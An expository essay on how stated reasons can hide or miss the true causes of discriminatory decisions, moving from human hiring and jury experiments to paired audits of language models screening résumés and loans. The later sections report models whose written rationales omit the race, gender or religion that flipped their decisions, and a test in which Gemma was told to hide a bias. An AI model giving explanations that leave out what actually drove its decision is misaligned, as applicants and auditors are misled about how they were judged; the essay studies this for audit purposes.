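In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe both the choice and the reason given for it. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) asked male students to choose a manager for a construction company. One of the two leading candidates had more education and the other had more experience. When the files did not mention gender, 76% of the students chose the better-educated candidate. When that candidate was a man and the other a woman, 75% chose him. When the better-educated candidate was a woman and the other a man, only 43% chose her.

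The students' stated priorities changed in the same way. About half ranked education as the most important qualification when the man had more of it, but only about a fifth did when the woman had more. Each student had a respectable reason, because both education and experience matter to a manager. Only someone comparing students who had seen different versions of the files could see the bias.

*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) found the same flexibility in judgments about candidates for police chief, some of whom were streetwise and others well educated. Participants changed their idea of what the job required to include whatever the male candidate offered, though they did not describe men and women as having different strengths. In a later experiment, participants who committed to criteria before learning the candidate's gender did not discriminate.

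This suggests that invented reasons can help cause discrimination as well as hide it. A person who wants to be fair may need a good argument for the man before choosing him, and loose criteria make one easy to find. If so, fixing the criteria in advance might help prevent bias, while requiring reasons after the decision would do little.

Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, studied jury selection in the United States, where the law forbids lawyers to remove potential jurors because of their race. Lawyers may remove some potential jurors without giving a reason, but a judge can require a race-neutral explanation. College students, law students and practising lawyers took the part of a prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant and chose whether to remove a journalist who had written about police misconduct or an executive who was sceptical of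 statistics. For some participants the journalist was Black and the executive white, and for others the reverse.

Participants removed the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% of the time when he was white. Their explanations seldom mentioned race and usually cited something in the juror's background. Only race differed between the two versions, so it must have decided at least 24 of every 77 removals of the Black journalist, or 31% (leaving aside sampling error). The articles about police misconduct would have been reason enough in many of the others. A judge who heard only the explanations could not have told the two kinds of case apart.

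The same thing can happen to real job applicants. In the New York audit that Pager describes, the applicants who took part rarely noticed open hostility. But when the researchers compared their experiences, they found employers who treated limited experience as disqualifying in a Black applicant and overlooked it in a white one. Pager and Western (2012), in *Identifying Discrimination at Work*, point out that the law protects only people who know they were treated unequally and can document it. An applicant who hears "we need more experience" cannot find out what the employer told somebody else.

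Some of the acceptable reasons employers give are true and still favour one group. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite law firms, investment banks and consulting firms, and observed recruitment at one company. More than half of the 120 ranked "cultural fit" as the most important criterion in a job interview. They often meant shared leisure interests, similar backgrounds and a familiar manner. They said so openly because they regarded fit as a legitimate part of the job.

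A recruiter at such a firm who writes "poor fit" may be giving the real reason rather than a pretext, but the reader still doesn't learn that "fit" meant rowing or skiing. Applicants who grew up with less money will tend to do worse on that criterion, whatever the recruiter thinks of them.

### Concealed reasons and unknown ones

Most of these studies cannot show whether people hide the real reason or do not know it. Employers who ignored Lakisha Washington's résumé might have done either. Norton, Vandello and Darley think people use acceptable criteria to appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others, but a student who knowingly favoured the man would have given the same answers. Fixing criteria in advance helps, but that does not show which explanation is right, because it keeps a sincere person from reinterpreting the job and also makes a dishonest person's inconsistency easier to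 see.

A follow-up by Uhlmann and Cohen (2007), *"I Think It, Therefore It's True"*, suggests that people who discriminate are sometimes sincere about their reasons. Participants who were first led to think of themselves as objective discriminated more, particularly if they held stereotyped beliefs. Thinking of themselves as objective could easily make people trust their first impressions, but it is hard to see why it would make them more willing to deceive.

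A researcher can get a clearer answer by studying choices that people have no motive to hide their reasons for. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe shoppers who compared four pairs of nylon stockings without knowing they were identical. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. The shoppers were probably unaware that position affected their choice, since preferring the right-hand side of a table is nothing to be ashamed of.

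The same article describes an experiment in which students read a file on a woman who had applied to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then reported how much each detail had affected their judgments. Their reports had little to do with the actual effects, except when they judged her intelligence. The reports closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file and knew only which details might matter.

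Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments by drawing on shared ideas of what a sensible reason would be. The Claude model that described carrying the one when it had added the numbers another way may have been doing something similar. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that the effects appeared only in comparisons between groups of participants. Someone who has seen one version of a file cannot know how they would have reacted to another, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean they have no insight into their own thinking. An auditor faces the same difficulty, because a recruiter also sees only one version of each applicant.

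The opposite approach keeps the motive for concealment but makes lying seem pointless. In *Current Stereotypes: A Little Fading, a Little Faking* (1971), Sigall and Page attached white students to a machine that supposedly detected their true attitudes. These students described Black Americans less favourably than students who answered without the machine. Presumably, the students without it were holding back views they knew they had.

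### Estimating what people will not admit

A *list experiment* lets people report an attitude without anyone learning which of them hold it. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 recruiters into two groups of 1,000. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I read cover letters" and "I hold first interviews by video". The second group sees the same three statements and a fourth, "I avoid hiring people over 55". Each recruiter reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones.

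If the first group reports an average of 1.6 true statements and the second an average of 1.9, the difference must come from the additional statement:

estimated share who avoid older applicants = 1.9 − 1.6 = 0.3, or 30%

A recruiter who answers "two" has not told the researchers anything about age. If only 10% of a third group say yes when an interviewer asks them directly, the remaining 20 percentage points are an estimate of concealment.

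The method assumes that recruiters count honestly and that the fourth statement does not change how they answer the others. It fails to protect anyone who would have to answer "four", since that answer reveals that they agree with every statement. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them. The method is also imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error around the 30% is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the direct question.

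*The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2017) used this method with 2,516 American participants, who answered on a computer, in private and anonymously. The estimated share who would be unhappy to have an openly gay manager was 67% higher with the list method than with a direct question, and the share who thought hiring discrimination based on sexual orientation should be legal was 71% higher. People evidently concealed views about work even when no employer, colleague or court could have traced the answers to them.

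These participants were members of the public, not recruiters, and the experiment measured their attitudes to gay managers, not their hiring decisions. More fundamentally, the method detects only attitudes that people know they have. Frank, who believes that he treats men and women equally, would leave a statement about avoiding women out of his total. A list experiment can therefore show that people conceal their attitudes, but a low estimate would not rule out implicit bias. Subtracting the estimate from a callback gap would not isolate implicit bias either, because the estimate measures attitudes and the gap measures conduct.

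Together, the experiments give good reason to think that both concealment and lack of awareness occur. They don't show how much each contributes to the callback gaps that researchers find among real employers.

### Preferences stated in job advertisements

Where law and custom permit it, employers have a reason to state their preferences in job advertisements. An employer who will consider only men, for example, can save time by saying so in advance, but saves none by explaining this to a woman in a rejection letter.

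Bertrand and Mullainathan note that job advertisements in the United States openly stated racial preferences before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that discrimination was then "a fact too evident for detection". Such advertisements became illegal, but the callback gap they measured nearly forty years later shows that unequal treatment continued.

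Some Dutch employers still state age preferences in job advertisements despite the law. *Context-Aware Discrimination Detection in Job Vacancies using Computational Language Models* cites automated searches of Dutch online vacancies from 2017 to 2019, which found open age discrimination in at least 0.16% to 0.24% of them, or thousands of violations a year. A manual check of 4,598 vacancies suggested that the true rate was about three times as high, which would still be less than 1%. Searching for suspect words also produces many false alarms, because a phrase like "we are a young company" does not exclude anyone by itself. These figures measure how often employers write down an age preference, but give little indication of how often they act on one.

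Chinese employers were far more open about gender. *Gender Discrimination in Job Ads* (2013), by Peter Kuhn and Kailing Shen, examined more than a million advertisements on a large Chinese job site. About one in ten requested a specific gender, and more than a third of the employers did so at least once. Men and women were requested about equally often, and requests for either were much rarer for jobs that required more education. Chinese law prohibited sex discrimination in general terms, but employers evidently did not expect to get into trouble for these advertisements.

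Kuhn and Shen's later paper, *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?* (2023), follows a Chinese job site that removed all gender requests overnight in 2019. Among the applicants whom employers called back, women's share rose by 61% in jobs that had previously asked for men, and men's share rose by 146% in jobs that had asked for women. Many more people applied for jobs that had excluded them, and employers treated those applicants surprisingly well, which suggests that many of the requests had expressed only weak preferences. But the jobs that became more mixed were not the most strongly gendered ones. Someone judging by the text of the ads would have concluded that discrimination ended in a day, while the change in callbacks was real but uneven.

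## Experiments that change one detail and read the model's reasons

An experimenter can give a language model the same job application under two different names and compare its decisions and written reasons. The first reading does not affect the second, because the model retains nothing from one application to the next unless somebody supplies it. A human recruiter reads each application under only one name, so nobody can find out what that recruiter would have written about it under another.

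### From planted hints to job applications

Researchers first ran these experiments with exam-style questions. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, credit Turpin and colleagues (2023) with showing that models often rely on hidden cues and leave them out of their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the work to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models seldom mentioned a hint, even when it had clearly influenced the answer.

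A typical hint is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans (2025) in which reasoning models acknowledged the influence of such hints in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models.

However, results on hints may not carry over to discrimination. A professor's opinion is unusual in an exam question, but nearly every application includes a name. There is also nothing shameful about following a professor's opinion, while citing a name as a reason for rejection would amount to admitting discrimination.

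### The paired method for rationales

The experimenter begins with pairs of applications that differ in one attribute. In a very strict version of this method, *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) fills in a fixed template for each person, such as a criminal defendant or a credit customer, then fills it in again with one field changed. The two texts differ only in one adjective and any pronouns that depend on it.

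Suppose an auditor takes 2,000 résumés, puts Greg Baker's name on one copy of each and Jamal Jones's on the other, and asks a model to give its reasons and then decide whether to advance the candidate. The decisions match in 1,920 pairs. In 60 pairs only the Baker version advances, and in 20 only the Jones version does. The gap in advancement rates is (60 − 20) / 2,000, or 2 percentage points.

If the name made no difference, a pair with differing decisions would be as likely to favour Jones as Baker. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from an even one:

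(|60 − 20| − 1)² / (60 + 20) = (40 − 1)² / 80 ≈ 19

The 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 19 or more less than once in 50,000 tests. An auditor who tests many attributes needs a higher threshold, because out of 100 attributes that don't affect the model's decisions, about five would exceed 3.84 by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of attributes. With 100 attributes, the statistic would have to exceed about 12.

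The auditor then reads both rationales in only the 80 flipped pairs, since a pair with matching decisions gives no sign that the name mattered. Suppose that in 10 of the 80 pairs, at least one rationale cites the name, or the race it suggests, as a reason. The citation rate is then 12.5%.

Arcuschin and colleagues call an attribute an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. Let *D*⁺ be the pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the attribute, and *D*⁻ the pairs in which it accepts only the version without it. Then:

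1. |*D*⁺| ≠ |*D*⁻|, by a margin that is significant on McNemar's test.
2. (pairs in which either rationale cites the attribute) / (|*D*⁺| + |*D*⁻|) ≤ 0.30

The name meets both conditions in the invented case. The definition is lenient towards the model in one respect, because a rationale that mentions an attribute only to dismiss it still counts as citing it. A model could write that race was "not a factor" and favour one race anyway, and its bias would not meet the definition.

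The citation rate can mislead because some flips are accidents of a model's random word choice, and Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one response to each version. In the invented case, chance could explain 40 of the 80 flips, 20 in each direction. A rationale that omits the name is accurate if the name made no difference. Even if all 10 citations fell among the other 40 flips, though, the rationales would still have omitted the name in 30 cases where it was decisive. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) measures these accidental changes directly by having the model score unchanged CVs several times.

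### A search for biases that nobody had listed

Most audits test attributes that the auditor already suspects. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for attributes to test. For each of three tasks, OpenAI's o3 model read 30 applications and proposed attributes that might sway a biased person, without seeing the tested models' answers. Other models then rewrote the applications to add or remove each attribute and checked that nothing else important had changed.

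This check removed 42% of the candidate attributes, and almost two-thirds of those for hiring. When the rewriting model replaced an elite university with a community college, it often also replaced a bachelor's degree with a lower one. One attempt to vary age produced no usable pairs, because changing the dates also changed the applicant's experience. The method found no age bias in hiring, but that may only be because it could not test for it cleanly.

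The seven models tested were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of its Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each model screened résumés for a software job, decided on loans, and selected university applicants. The table shows how many models had each unverbalized bias.

| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured ethnic minorities | Other biases |
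|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish speakers (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religions (1) |
| University admission | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

The effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. Excluding Grok, all 22 findings on gender favoured women and all 21 on race or ethnicity favoured the minority. These 43 findings are not independent, because the search often found the same bias in the same model in several ways, such as by changing pronouns in one test and first names in another.

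In one of the loan tests, the two versions differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one such pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

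Claude probably omitted religion from its rationales in more than half of the cases where religion was decisive. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Religion must therefore account for at least the difference, about 90 flips. Rationales cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs, or about 43. Even if all 43 were among those 90 flips, Claude would have omitted religion in about half of them, leaving aside sampling error. The 12.4% alone is not enough to determine how much higher the real share is.

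Claude also assessed a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 pairs of applications, stating a minority ethnicity raised the approval rate by 6.0 percentage points. The written reasons cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the pairs where the decision changed.

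The models' rationales mentioned other factors much more often, including some of the most influential. Moving an applicant's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18. In both tests, the rationales cited the factor every time the decision flipped. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the rationales about whether location affects a model's decisions, but almost nothing about whether ethnicity does.

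### Realistic details and silent reasoning

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found the race and gender biases in the hiring task by hand, using the same collection of résumés. They started from the simple set-up of earlier studies, in which a model reads a résumé with a name that suggests race and gender, along with an instruction not to discriminate. On average across four versions of the instruction, none of the open models they tested had a racial gap above 2 percentage points.

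The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap in Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points, and every gap that appeared favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men. The bias persisted at a similar size after the researchers deleted the warm phrases about people from all backgrounds on Meta's page, which might have explained its direction.

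Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the details about Meta when they answered only yes or no. When they had to reason first, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everybody under that rule, so an older Claude model took its place.)

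Karvonen and Marks then checked the written reasons for race and gender, using keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of either. They looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which was trained to reason at length, in a scenario where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name or pronouns flipped its decision on 63 résumés, but they found no acknowledgment of a demographic factor in its reasoning for any of them.

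Zero out of 63 could plausibly occur if the model acknowledged such a factor in up to about 5% of its rationales. Even at that rate, an auditor who read one rationale that didn't mention the name would learn almost nothing about whether the name mattered.

Since the rationales were no help, the researchers corrected the bias inside the model. At each stage of its processing, a model represents a text as a long list of numbers, written here as a vector *v*. Karvonen and Marks fed in short artificial scenarios about people of different races and averaged the vectors for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* that tracks race. The position of an application along that direction is ⟨*v*, *u*⟩, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The correction is:

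*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 2 and 6, so *b* is 4. If Baker's application lies at 2.5 and Jones's at 5.5, the correction moves both to 4 and leaves the rest of each vector unchanged. The researchers applied it at every layer and to every word or word fragment, and did the same with a second direction for gender.

The correction usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked on résumés without names, where the only clue was membership in an alumni group from a historically Black or mostly white college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

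Removing the race direction gives evidence about causes that does not depend on what the model writes. If the gap disappears, then information about race, or something closely tied to it, was influencing the decisions. This inference does not transfer directly to the rationales that never mentioned race. The correction requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to open models, and the rationales they searched came from commercial ones.

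Paired tests can also miss demographic effects inside a model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that changing only demographic details altered how strongly a model's internal state matched its representation of expertise, even where behavioural tests found no difference. Artificially strengthening or weakening that representation changed hiring rates. A model with no callback gap in one test might therefore have one under different instructions, as happened when Karvonen and Marks added the details about Meta.

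### Whether asking for reasons reduces bias

The evidence is mixed on whether a model decides more fairly when it has to explain itself first. The gap disappeared when three commercial models reasoned about Meta's applicants, but it returned under the 10% rule.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 18 models. They wrote a nameless résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a particular ethnicity and gender. One version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, another Tamil and Indian classical dance. The models either compared each version with the original or scored every version from 1 to 100. Some prompts asked for the verdict or score alone, and others asked for two or three sentences of explanation first.

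Asking for an explanation slightly widened the average difference between the most and least favoured groups. In direct comparisons, the difference in win rates rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. In the scoring task, the difference in how often each group had a top-scoring résumé for a job rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points.

Some models became fairer and others less fair, which these averages hide. Neither group was large enough to rule out chance, since at least 14 of the 18 models would have to move in the same direction to pass the usual sign test. So the experiment does not show that explanations make bias worse, but it gives employers no reason to rely on them to reduce it.

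*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* reports a similarly mixed result, that reasoning resolves some biases but creates more. A comparison by Arcuschin and colleagues suggests that reasoning might mainly change which biases a model has. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were built from the same pretrained model, but only QwQ was trained to reason at length. On the loan task, each had three unverbalized biases. Both favoured ethnic minorities, but QwQ also favoured women, while the other model favoured a formal tone. Both models cited about 97% of the attributes that significantly affected their decisions often enough for the researchers not to count them as unverbalized. Reasoning therefore did not improve disclosure here, as Chua and Evans found it did with planted hints.

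Requiring a model to record its evidence before it gives scores may help more than asking it for reasons. Tapwal and colleagues had models compare document summaries, some of which carried misleading labels about who or what had written them. The model first had to write notes on each criterion, citing passages from the document. It could not change those notes, and it had to base its scores and final choice on them alone. This made both the choices and the explanations markedly less sensitive to the labels.

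The procedure resembles the experiment in which people who committed to hiring criteria before learning a candidate's gender did not discriminate. For job applications, it would probably work best if the model wrote its notes before seeing the name, because the name could otherwise influence the notes.

### How reliable the counts are

Arcuschin and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to decide whether a rationale cited an attribute. This is a weak point because the method depends on telling a citation from a passing mention. Two of the researchers labelled 100 rationales, and the model's labels matched their consensus on 84. Its errors were more often false citations than missed ones. False citations cause the method to miss unverbalized biases rather than report ones that don't exist.

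The researchers also tested the method on known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants, either openly or while hiding it. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. In all six failures, the grading model had misclassified ordinary financial language as a citation.

The exact choice of a 30% threshold matters fairly little because models mostly cited an attribute either very often or hardly ever. Only about 8% of attributes had citation rates between 20% and 40% in the flipped pairs. A harder problem is that the grading model does not recognise indirect citations, such as praise for membership of a club whose members nearly all belong to one group.

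Effects of a few percentage points can still be large enough to worry about. The models' average gap was 3.4 percentage points, close to the 3.2-point gap in callbacks between white and Black names among human employers in Boston and Chicago. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effects as smaller than those in studies of human employers, but the 50% callback gap they cite is a relative difference. The models do look less biased in relative terms, because they accept more people. In one of the hiring tests, acceptance rates were around 28%, so a 3-point gap would change an applicant's chances by about a tenth.

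The exact sizes of the effects are more open to doubt. The researchers call their estimates lower bounds because strict tests miss small biases. But strict tests also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, since an effect that happens to look large is more likely to pass. When the researchers retested nine hiring attributes on Gemma 3 12B with newly written variations, the four that the search had flagged moved acceptance by 0.2 to 2.6 points, and the five it had not flagged moved it by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Every effect kept the same direction each time, so the direction of these biases is probably more reliable than their size.

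Each experiment also covers a narrow situation. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single job description for hiring, and Karvonen and Marks generally used none. The models whose rationales they examined date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models might cite demographic factors more or less often, so an auditor should repeat the test on the model an employer uses.

### Omission, concealment and intent

When changing one detail flips a model's decision and its written reasons don't mention that detail, this does not show that the model is concealing anything. When Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma to hide a bias, the results had the same form as those from models given no such instruction. The method can detect the omission in both cases, but it cannot distinguish a model that withholds a reason from one that has no access to it.

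The stated reason may be true but incomplete. In the janitor's case, the word "Caucasian" might have made Claude more suspicious of the income, and that suspicion might have caused the rejection.

Some commentators dispute that the bias in favour of women and Black applicants is a mistake. Developers have faced far more criticism over models that disadvantage women and minorities than over the reverse, so a company might be content with a small bias in the other direction, especially if the model never mentions it. On this view, the unstated favouritism is close to what developers wanted, so it is a poor example of a bias that survived their efforts to remove it.

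The evidence for this is thin. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but only as a hypothesis. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* found that demographic effects grew after instruction tuning, which fits the idea. But the models in that study also penalised disabled candidates, which a developer worried about its reputation is unlikely to have chosen. In Tan and colleagues' Singapore study, the 18 models tended to favour résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men and ranked those suggesting Malay or Indian women near the bottom, which doesn't fit an overcorrection in favour of disadvantaged groups.

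An auditor can leave open whether anyone intended a difference in treatment. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected a university applicant called Christopher Taylor, describing his score on the SAT, an American entrance exam, as "not competitive". It admitted Christina Taylor with the same score and suggested that the exam might not fully reflect her ability. Christopher would learn nothing from the explanation for his rejection about the role of his gender, whether or not anyone at Google wanted that result.

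### Why the rationales omit the attribute

These experiments show that models leave attributes that change their decisions out of their written reasons. Gaps in the training text might cause the omission, but the experiments can't establish this because nobody varied the training text. Some of the results fit that explanation, and others suggest different causes.

Models may have learned from human documents which reasons usually go with which decisions, and the results for good English fit this explanation fairly well. In hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points and appeared in the rationales of 79% of responses. In loan decisions it also helped applicants, but Gemma 3 12B cited it in only 1% of flipped cases. Recruiters often write about communication skills, while lenders explain refusals with credit scores and debts.

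However, a model could learn which reasons are customary from people who aren't concealing their real ones. Gemma 3 27B favoured loan applications in a formal tone but cited tone in only 2.4% of flipped cases. A loan officer who dislikes chatty applications has little to be ashamed of, so the omission looks more like that of the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right and never mentioned the stockings' position. Lenders may seldom write about tone because they don't notice that it affects them or don't think of it as a reason.

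Grok's behaviour suggests that post-training matters too. In university admissions, Grok discussed applicants' likely minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. It inferred that one applicant probably belonged to an underrepresented minority and wrote that this "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it sometimes noted demographic details and called them irrelevant. Developers probably pretrain their models on much of the same text, so a difference this large more likely comes from how each company later trained its model to reason and respond. If so, developers could make models much more open about demographic factors without changing the pretraining data.

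The direction of the bias is another reason for caution. Employers in the American field experiments tended to favour white names, and these models favoured Black ones, so the models were not simply copying those employers' decisions. They might still have copied the way employers explain decisions. To separate the influence of the pretraining text from that of post-training, researchers could run the paired test on the same model before and after post-training and read the rationales each time. Arcuschin and colleagues propose this comparison to explain the direction of the bias, but it would also help explain why the rationales don't mention the name. If the pretrained model already omitted the name when it wrote as a recruiter, the omission more likely came from the pretraining text. If it cited the name and stopped doing so after post-training, post-training would be the more likely source.

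## What patterns across many rationales reveal

A model's rationales can differ because of an applicant's name even if none of them mentions it. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of résumés, identical except for the names Greg Baker and Jamal Jones, tells the model that every applicant has failed, and asks for the reasons. "Limited leadership experience" appears in 100 of Baker's rationales and 140 of Jones's. Each of the 140 looks reasonable on its own. But because the paired résumés differ only in the name, the name must account for at least 40 of the 140 (29%), leaving aside chance, though the auditor can't tell which ones.

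A small sample would not be enough to find this. Suppose that only Jones's rationale contains the phrase in 90 of the 1,000 pairs, and only Baker's in 50. McNemar's test gives a value of 10.9, above the threshold of 3.84. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 9 to 5 and the value would be 0.6.

Text-based audits are useful because they need no access to a model's internals and can find unequal treatment even when both applicants get the same decision. The auditor had to fix the outcome in advance, though. Otherwise, a model that rejected Jones more often would write more about his weaknesses simply because it had more rejections to explain.

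### Warmer words for women

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind on hiring recommendations. It took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection and made twelve versions of each. Six presented the applicant as a woman and six as a man, and within each six the applicant was white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab or Native American. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptive phrases, and in a passage on memberships, background and sometimes languages. To reflect how people often describe women and men, the women's versions contained words like "empathetic" and "caring", and the men's versions contained words like "decisive" and "strong".

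Five models received every version: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, and small models from Meta and Mistral. Each played two roles. One was a regular recruiter with 4 to 10 years' experience, who often relied on intuition under time pressure and had no training in avoiding bias. The other was a senior expert with 10 to 25 years' experience, who followed standard procedures and had training in fairness. The models estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences, each in a separate request.

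The researchers compared the recommendations using dictionaries that psychologists had developed for studying stereotypes. A program picked out the adjectives and counted how many expressed warmth (sociability or morality), agency (assertiveness) or competence (ability). If two of a recommendation's ten adjectives express warmth, its warmth share is 20%.

In every model and both roles, women's recommendations had a higher warmth share than men's, by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, and a lower agency share, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Even the largest gap is about one adjective in 45, too small to notice in a single recommendation. The senior expert's training in fairness made little difference. In that role, the warmth gap narrowed slightly in four models and the agency gap in three.

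However, the résumés already described the women more warmly, so the models might have been repeating what they read. To check this, the researchers deleted from both recommendations every adjective that appeared in only one of the two résumés. Deleting only the words in each person's own résumé would have been unfair, because it would have removed "strong" from the men's recommendations but not the women's. The researchers tested their method by giving each woman the man's recommendation word for word, and it correctly found no difference.

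Most of the gap disappeared. In the recruiter's role, the warmth gap fell to between 0 and 1.3 points and the agency gap to between 0 and 0.5. DeepSeek kept 70% of its warmth gap, while GPT-4o-mini and Mistral had no significant warmth gap left. The deletion may have removed too much, because a model could have chosen a word like "caring" without copying it.

To separate the effect of names from that of descriptions, the researchers also combined men's names with the women's descriptions, and women's names with the men's, for 300 of the résumés. With the descriptions held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimated salary by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models in the recruiter's role. But the same change hardly affected the recommendations. Only one of 16 estimates of its effect on warmth and agency, across both roles, was significant, and it went against the stereotype.

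An auditor who looked only at the wording of these recommendations would therefore have missed the bias in the salary estimates. The margins of error were about 0.4 to 0.9 points, so the names might still have had a small effect on the wording. The models also wrote the recommendations separately from the salary estimates, so this result is not an example of a rationale omitting the reason for the decision it explains.

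Differences by race formed no clear pattern. The researchers made 130 comparisons of warmth and agency between racial groups in the senior role. Of these, 48 were significant, 27 in the direction of the stereotype and 21 against it. Only 30 held up under three ways of counting adjectives, and 17 of those went against the stereotype. This may have been a poor test of race, since the models often did not recognise the group a version was meant to suggest. When asked, they identified the white versions as white in only 8% of answers.

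### Averages that hide differences

Comparing averages can also miss differences that go in both directions. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed 928,568 résumé summaries from four models, varying only the applicant's name. Three sentences of each summary stated facts, and the fourth assessed how well the applicant suited the job. Average length differed between groups by less than one word, and average tone hardly differed.

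The researchers also ran each request twice with the same name, to see how much the wording changed when the name did not. They counted how often changing the name altered the fourth sentence more than 95% of these repeats had. For GPT-4o-mini, changes that large were about as common with a new name as with the same one, but for the three open models they were clearly more common with a new name. In one summary for a chief executive's job, a model wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same applicant had a Black man's name, the summary simply mentioned experience of "staff management".

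Two models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10. When they read the résumés directly, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, these differences became negligible, but individual scores became less stable. The share of résumés whose score varied by two points or more across the eight names rose from 5.4% to 14.0% with one scoring model and from 8.1% to 20.6% with the other. These summaries would have passed an audit of group averages, even though changing an applicant's name could change their score.

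It is less clear that race or gender caused the large changes. Between 72% and 88% of them were in summaries that also varied a lot when the name stayed the same. Large changes were less common between two names of the same race, which suggests that race played a role, although those names also shared a surname, so less of the text had changed.

### Explaining the same decision to different people

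Unequal explanations can do harm even when decisions are fair. If one applicant receives three specific reasons and another receives a single vague sentence, only the first can dispute the reasons or try to improve. Veldanda tested for unequal explanations by fixing the decision in the prompt and changing only a demographic detail. The study gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law, which produced 400 pairs of explanations.

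The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average. All eight measures in the study, including tone, hedging and reading level, showed highly significant differences. But these headline results are weak evidence of discrimination, because they don't show who got the longer or warmer explanation. A 10-word difference counts as 10 whichever person got the longer explanation, so differences in opposite directions never cancel out. Two explanations written for the same person would often differ too, and the study didn't measure how much. In a small comparison of this kind by Keita and colleagues, the job lists that GPT-4o-mini produced for a man and a woman overlapped as much as two lists it produced from the same prompt.

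Veldanda's results by direction are more informative. The table compares the first group's explanations with the second's, and an asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

| Groups compared | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities and white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older and younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
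| Muslims and Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |

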